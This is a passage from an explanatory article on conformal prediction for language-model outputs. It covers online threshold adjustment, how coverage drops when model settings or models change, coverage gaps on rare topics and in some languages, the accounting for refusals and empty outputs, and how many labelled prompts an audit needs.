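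Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold while the system runs. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, study a rule that changes the working error rate after every prompt:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − 1) after a failure, or old rate + γ × α after a success

With α = 10% and a step size γ of 0.01, a failure lowers the rate by 0.9 points and a success raises it by 0.1 points, so the two balance when one prompt in ten fails. After T prompts, the observed failure rate must lie within (0.9 + γ)/(Tγ) of the 10% target. This bound is 1.8 points for 5,000 prompts, and it holds for any prompts, even if they change over time.

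This is still an average, now over time, so all the failures can still fall on rare topics. Someone also has to check after each prompt whether the output was correct. That is easy with the benchmark questions in the study, which have known answers, but the operator of a chatbot that writes biographies will rarely find out whether a biography was correct.

### When the model or its settings change

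Coverage can also fall while the prompts stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models with 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options. Operators often reduce the precision of a model's stored numbers to save memory.

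On MMLU-Pro with a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. The researchers also tested the model at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, using thresholds calibrated on each of the other 11 combinations of settings. Coverage then averaged 63.9%, and was 50.8% for the worst combination.

For example, suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A cut-off of 0.25 keeps the second option at the higher temperature but drops it at the lower one, where the answer set then fails whenever the second option is correct.

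The MMLU-Pro example is a severe case. Most of the failures occurred at low temperatures, and in other tests a mismatch reduced coverage only slightly or raised it above the target. An operator who expects to change the settings can calibrate under each combination and use the most lenient threshold. This protects coverage under all of them but makes the answer sets larger.

Replacing the model has a similar effect on claim filters. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a filter's threshold on GPT-4 output that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand, then applied the filter to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Coverage could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest on competition mathematics. With some scores, the filter still met the target on Qwen3-4B but deleted many more true claims,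 and with the same scores it missed the target on another model. An operator who replaces the model therefore has to label new outputs, even if the new model is better.

### Do the results apply to current models?

The main evidence on little-known people and hard questions comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, and current models are far more accurate. Yao and colleagues tested coverage by language on the much newer gpt-6-luna and still found it a few points below the target in some languages, though chance may explain part of the shortfall.

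Chen and colleagues provide some newer evidence on little-known people, although it concerns accuracy, not coverage. They used 198 names from a part of FActScore reserved for less well-known people. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, wrote better biographies when given the person's Wikipedia page. With the page, the small Qwen3-4B did about as well as either of them.

This suggests that strong models from 2025 still had gaps in what they knew about obscure people. The size of the improvement is uncertain because a checking model judged each biography against the same Wikipedia page, which favors biographies written from that page over those that contain true facts from elsewhere.

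Even if retrieval removes most errors about obscure people, it may create a new gap between topics the document library covers well and topics it doesn't. Chen and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval, so every model received a page that contained the answer. A real search may return a page about someone else with the same name. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that failed retrieval undermines its method's premise, and that a stricter cut-off alone can't make up for an unreliable score.

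In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested a filter on answers in which they had replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with convincing false ones. Coverage dropped sharply, and it dropped further as the share of false claims grew. Coverage recovered when they also added enough false claims to the calibration answers, but the filter then returned nothing for many more prompts. If retrieval mostly fails on obscure topics, answers on those topics would resemble the altered ones, while the rest of the calibration set would resemble the unaltered ones. A single threshold would then be too lenient for the obscure topics.

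Larger models did not reliably produce better confidence scores. Chen and colleagues scored claims with Qwen3 models of different sizes, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one, measured by how often the filtered answer still contained enough correct information.

None of these studies measures coverage on rare topics for a current model with retrieval. Chen and colleagues ran their filter on whole datasets without separating the little-known people. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers questions that need several rounds of retrieval, but it used sets of 60 questions, so a group as small as TriviaQA's hardest 7.5% would have only four or five questions per set.

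### Why a more accurate model can have the same gap

The gap may not shrink as models improve. The developer calibrates again for each new model, and the ordinary method then lowers the threshold until about 10% of outputs fail. A better model therefore lets the system keep more text, but doesn't lower the overall failure rate.

In the invented example, required thresholds ran from 0 to 0.5 on common topics and from 0 to 1 on rare ones. If a better model halved all of them, the single threshold for a 90% target would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The filter would then keep 75% of claims instead of 50%, but coverage would still be 100% on common topics and 50% on rare ones.

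If the new model improves only on rare topics, so that their required thresholds also run from 0 to 0.5, both groups have 90% coverage and the gap disappears. So the gap depends on whether the new model improves more on rare topics than on common ones. A better score for rare topics can also close it.

High enough overall accuracy can limit failures in a group without filtering, because the α/w limit also applies to unfiltered answers. If no more than 2% of unfiltered answers fail overall, the failure rate in a group with a fifth of the prompts can't exceed 10%. To guarantee the same 10% limit for a group with 1.5% of the prompts, the overall failure rate has to be 0.15% or less.

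Between these levels, a system can exceed its target overall without a filter and still miss it for a group. If 20% of questions are on rare topics, and 99% of answers on common topics and 80% on rare topics are free of false claims, the overall figure is 95.2%. A filter with a 90% target would delete nothing, and rare topics would remain 10 points short. This happened with GPT-4.1's extraction from drug labels. Operators may also respond to a better model by promising 99% instead of 90%. For a group that makes up 1.5% of questions, the overall error rate would then have to fall further, to 0.015%, to guarantee that the group meets the target.

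### What an operator can do about it

The table compares five choices in the original 80/20 example. It assumes that the operator can recognise a rare topic before answering and that claim scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Coverage, common topics | Claims kept, common topics | Coverage, rare topics | Claims kept, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise 90% on average | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
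| Answer only on common topics | 90% | 55% | no answers | 0% |
| Delete more on rare topics | 90% | 55% | 90% | 10% |
| Promise only 50% on rare topics | 90% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Decline 80% of rare prompts at random | 90% | 55% | 90%, if refusals count as successes | 10% |

An operator can promise an average without extra work, provided that they say it is an average and specify the prompts it is based on. For example, they could fairly say "In tests on 5,000 general health questions, 90% of answers contained no false claims", but not "This answer is 90% certain to be correct".

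How well restricting the scope works depends on how well the system can recognise prompts outside it. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of rare prompts and lets all the common ones through. Rare topics then make up 2.4% of the remaining prompts, and fewer people get a bad answer. But calibrating on this new mix lowers the single threshold from 0.50 to 0.46, so coverage on the rare prompts the classifier misses falls from 50% to 46%.

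Deleting more claims on rare topics reaches the full 90%, but in this example it removes nine out of ten claims. A reader who wanted a biography may get one or two sentences.

Cherian and colleagues developed a way to lower the promised probability that an answer contains no errors. For medical answers, they set this probability for each prompt so that the filter would usually keep at least 70% of the claims. The promised probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. The method guarantees that these probabilities are accurate, so among answers given a probability between 70% and 80%, the share without errors should also fall in that range. The developer can require this separately within each named group. The method makes the uncertainty visible, but a patient can't do much with an answer about drug doses that is 55% likely to be free of errors.

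Declining to answer needs careful accounting, because a claim filter counts an empty output as a success. If c is the coverage and a share e₀ of outputs are empty, coverage among the answers that people actually see is

(c − e₀)/(1 − e₀)

In the last row of the table, coverage among non-empty outputs is (90% − 80%)/(100% − 80%) = 50%. The rare topics meet the target, but half of the answers that people see still contain a false claim. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of non-empty outputs and the coverage among them, since filters with high targets often return nothing.

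A real system would decline the prompts that look riskiest, not a random selection. *SConU* (2025) screens out questions that look unlike the calibration set. In its medical tests, which grouped questions by the size of the answer set, more calibration data lowered the error rate in the worst group but left it above the permitted level. Screening out unusual questions brought it below that level. However, the lower rate applies only to questions that pass the screen, and the excluded questions may come from people with rare conditions.

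### When is an average good enough?

The average failure rate is the right figure for anyone who pays for all the failures. If a company pays staff to correct faulty summaries, and each takes about the same time to fix, the average rate determines how many people it needs. An insurer that covered a system's mistakes would also need the average rate, but measured on the client's own prompts. The study by Lin and colleagues has five authors, three of whom work at the reinsurance company Munich Re.

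An ordinary filter also doesn't increase the number of faulty answers on rare topics, because deleting claims can't add a false one. In the invented example, almost every unfiltered answer contains a false claim, so 50% coverage on rare topics is a large improvement. The single threshold keeps slightly more text overall in that example, and it avoids the unstable thresholds of very small groups.

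The argument against relying on the average is that some failures do more harm than others, and the same people keep experiencing them. Someone who asks about a famous actor can check the answer in seconds, but someone who asks about a rare drug interaction, or who reads only Khmer, may have no other source. These users have the most reason to rely on a guarantee, but it may be least accurate for them. Cherian and colleagues warn that methods with only an average guarantee risk doing systematically worse on the most safety-critical examples.

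An average therefore seems acceptable for planning and comparing systems, but not for labeling individual answers unless the operator has checked the groups that matter. The filter may still be worth using either way, since most of the harm comes from a label that makes people trust an answer too much.

The experiments on coverage gaps used benchmarks and fixed collections of documents, not the prompts that people send to a product, so their percentages don't transfer to a product's guarantee. A company that publishes a guarantee should state the model version and settings, the source and date of the calibration prompts, the number of false claims allowed, the share of empty outputs, and coverage in each important group.

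### How many labelled prompts does an audit need?

To estimate a coverage of c to within a margin of m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c)/m²

labelled prompts. For 90% coverage and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or 139 prompts. All of them must come from the group in question. If the group makes up 1.5% of traffic and the auditor samples at random, it takes about 139/0.015 ≈ 9,300 prompts to find that many.

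| Expected coverage | Margin | Labelled prompts from the group | Random prompts, group with 7.5% of traffic | Random prompts, group with 1.5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 139 | 1,900 | 9,300 |
| 80% | 5 points | 246 | 3,300 | 16,400 |
| 90% | 3 points | 385 | 5,100 | 25,700 |

The figures for random sampling are averages, so half the time the sample will contain too few prompts from the group. To be 95% sure of getting 139 prompts from a group that makes up 1.5% of all prompts, the auditor needs to sample about 10,700 at random.

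If a program can recognise the group, an auditor doesn't need to sample at random. For example, they can search the logs by page views and label only 139 prompts about little-known people. Checking coverage also takes less work than calibration, because only the claims that survive the filter need labels. If biographies start with 25 claims and the filter keeps a fifth of them, 139 biographies contain about 700 claims to check. If someone has to read each prompt to identify the group, as with questions that have a hidden legal complication, the auditor still needs the larger random samples, though most of those prompts only need sorting and not a full check.

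A sample of 139 is enough to reveal a large gap but not a small one. If the auditor reports a problem whenever measured coverage is more than 5 points below a 90% target, a group with a true coverage of 82% would trigger a report about 80% of the time. A group with 87%, the figure for people with low page views in the experiment by Noh and colleagues, would trigger one only about 25% of the time. Detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 840 labelled prompts.

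Checking many groups also increases the number of prompts needed for each one. With 77 groups, an operator needs about 420 prompts per group to keep the stricter margin of 3.4 standard errors at the same 5 points. Overlapping groups can share prompts, but an operator with a limited budget will probably do better to check only a few groups where errors would be most harmful.

After the audit, the operator can track how a changing prompt mix affects coverage without new labels. The operator counts the prompts in each group, multiplies each group's share by its audited coverage, and adds the results to estimate current overall coverage. In the 80/20 example, if rare topics have grown to 35% of prompts, overall coverage has fallen to about 82.5%. The operator needs new labels after changing the model, the temperature or the document library, because coverage within the groups may have changed.
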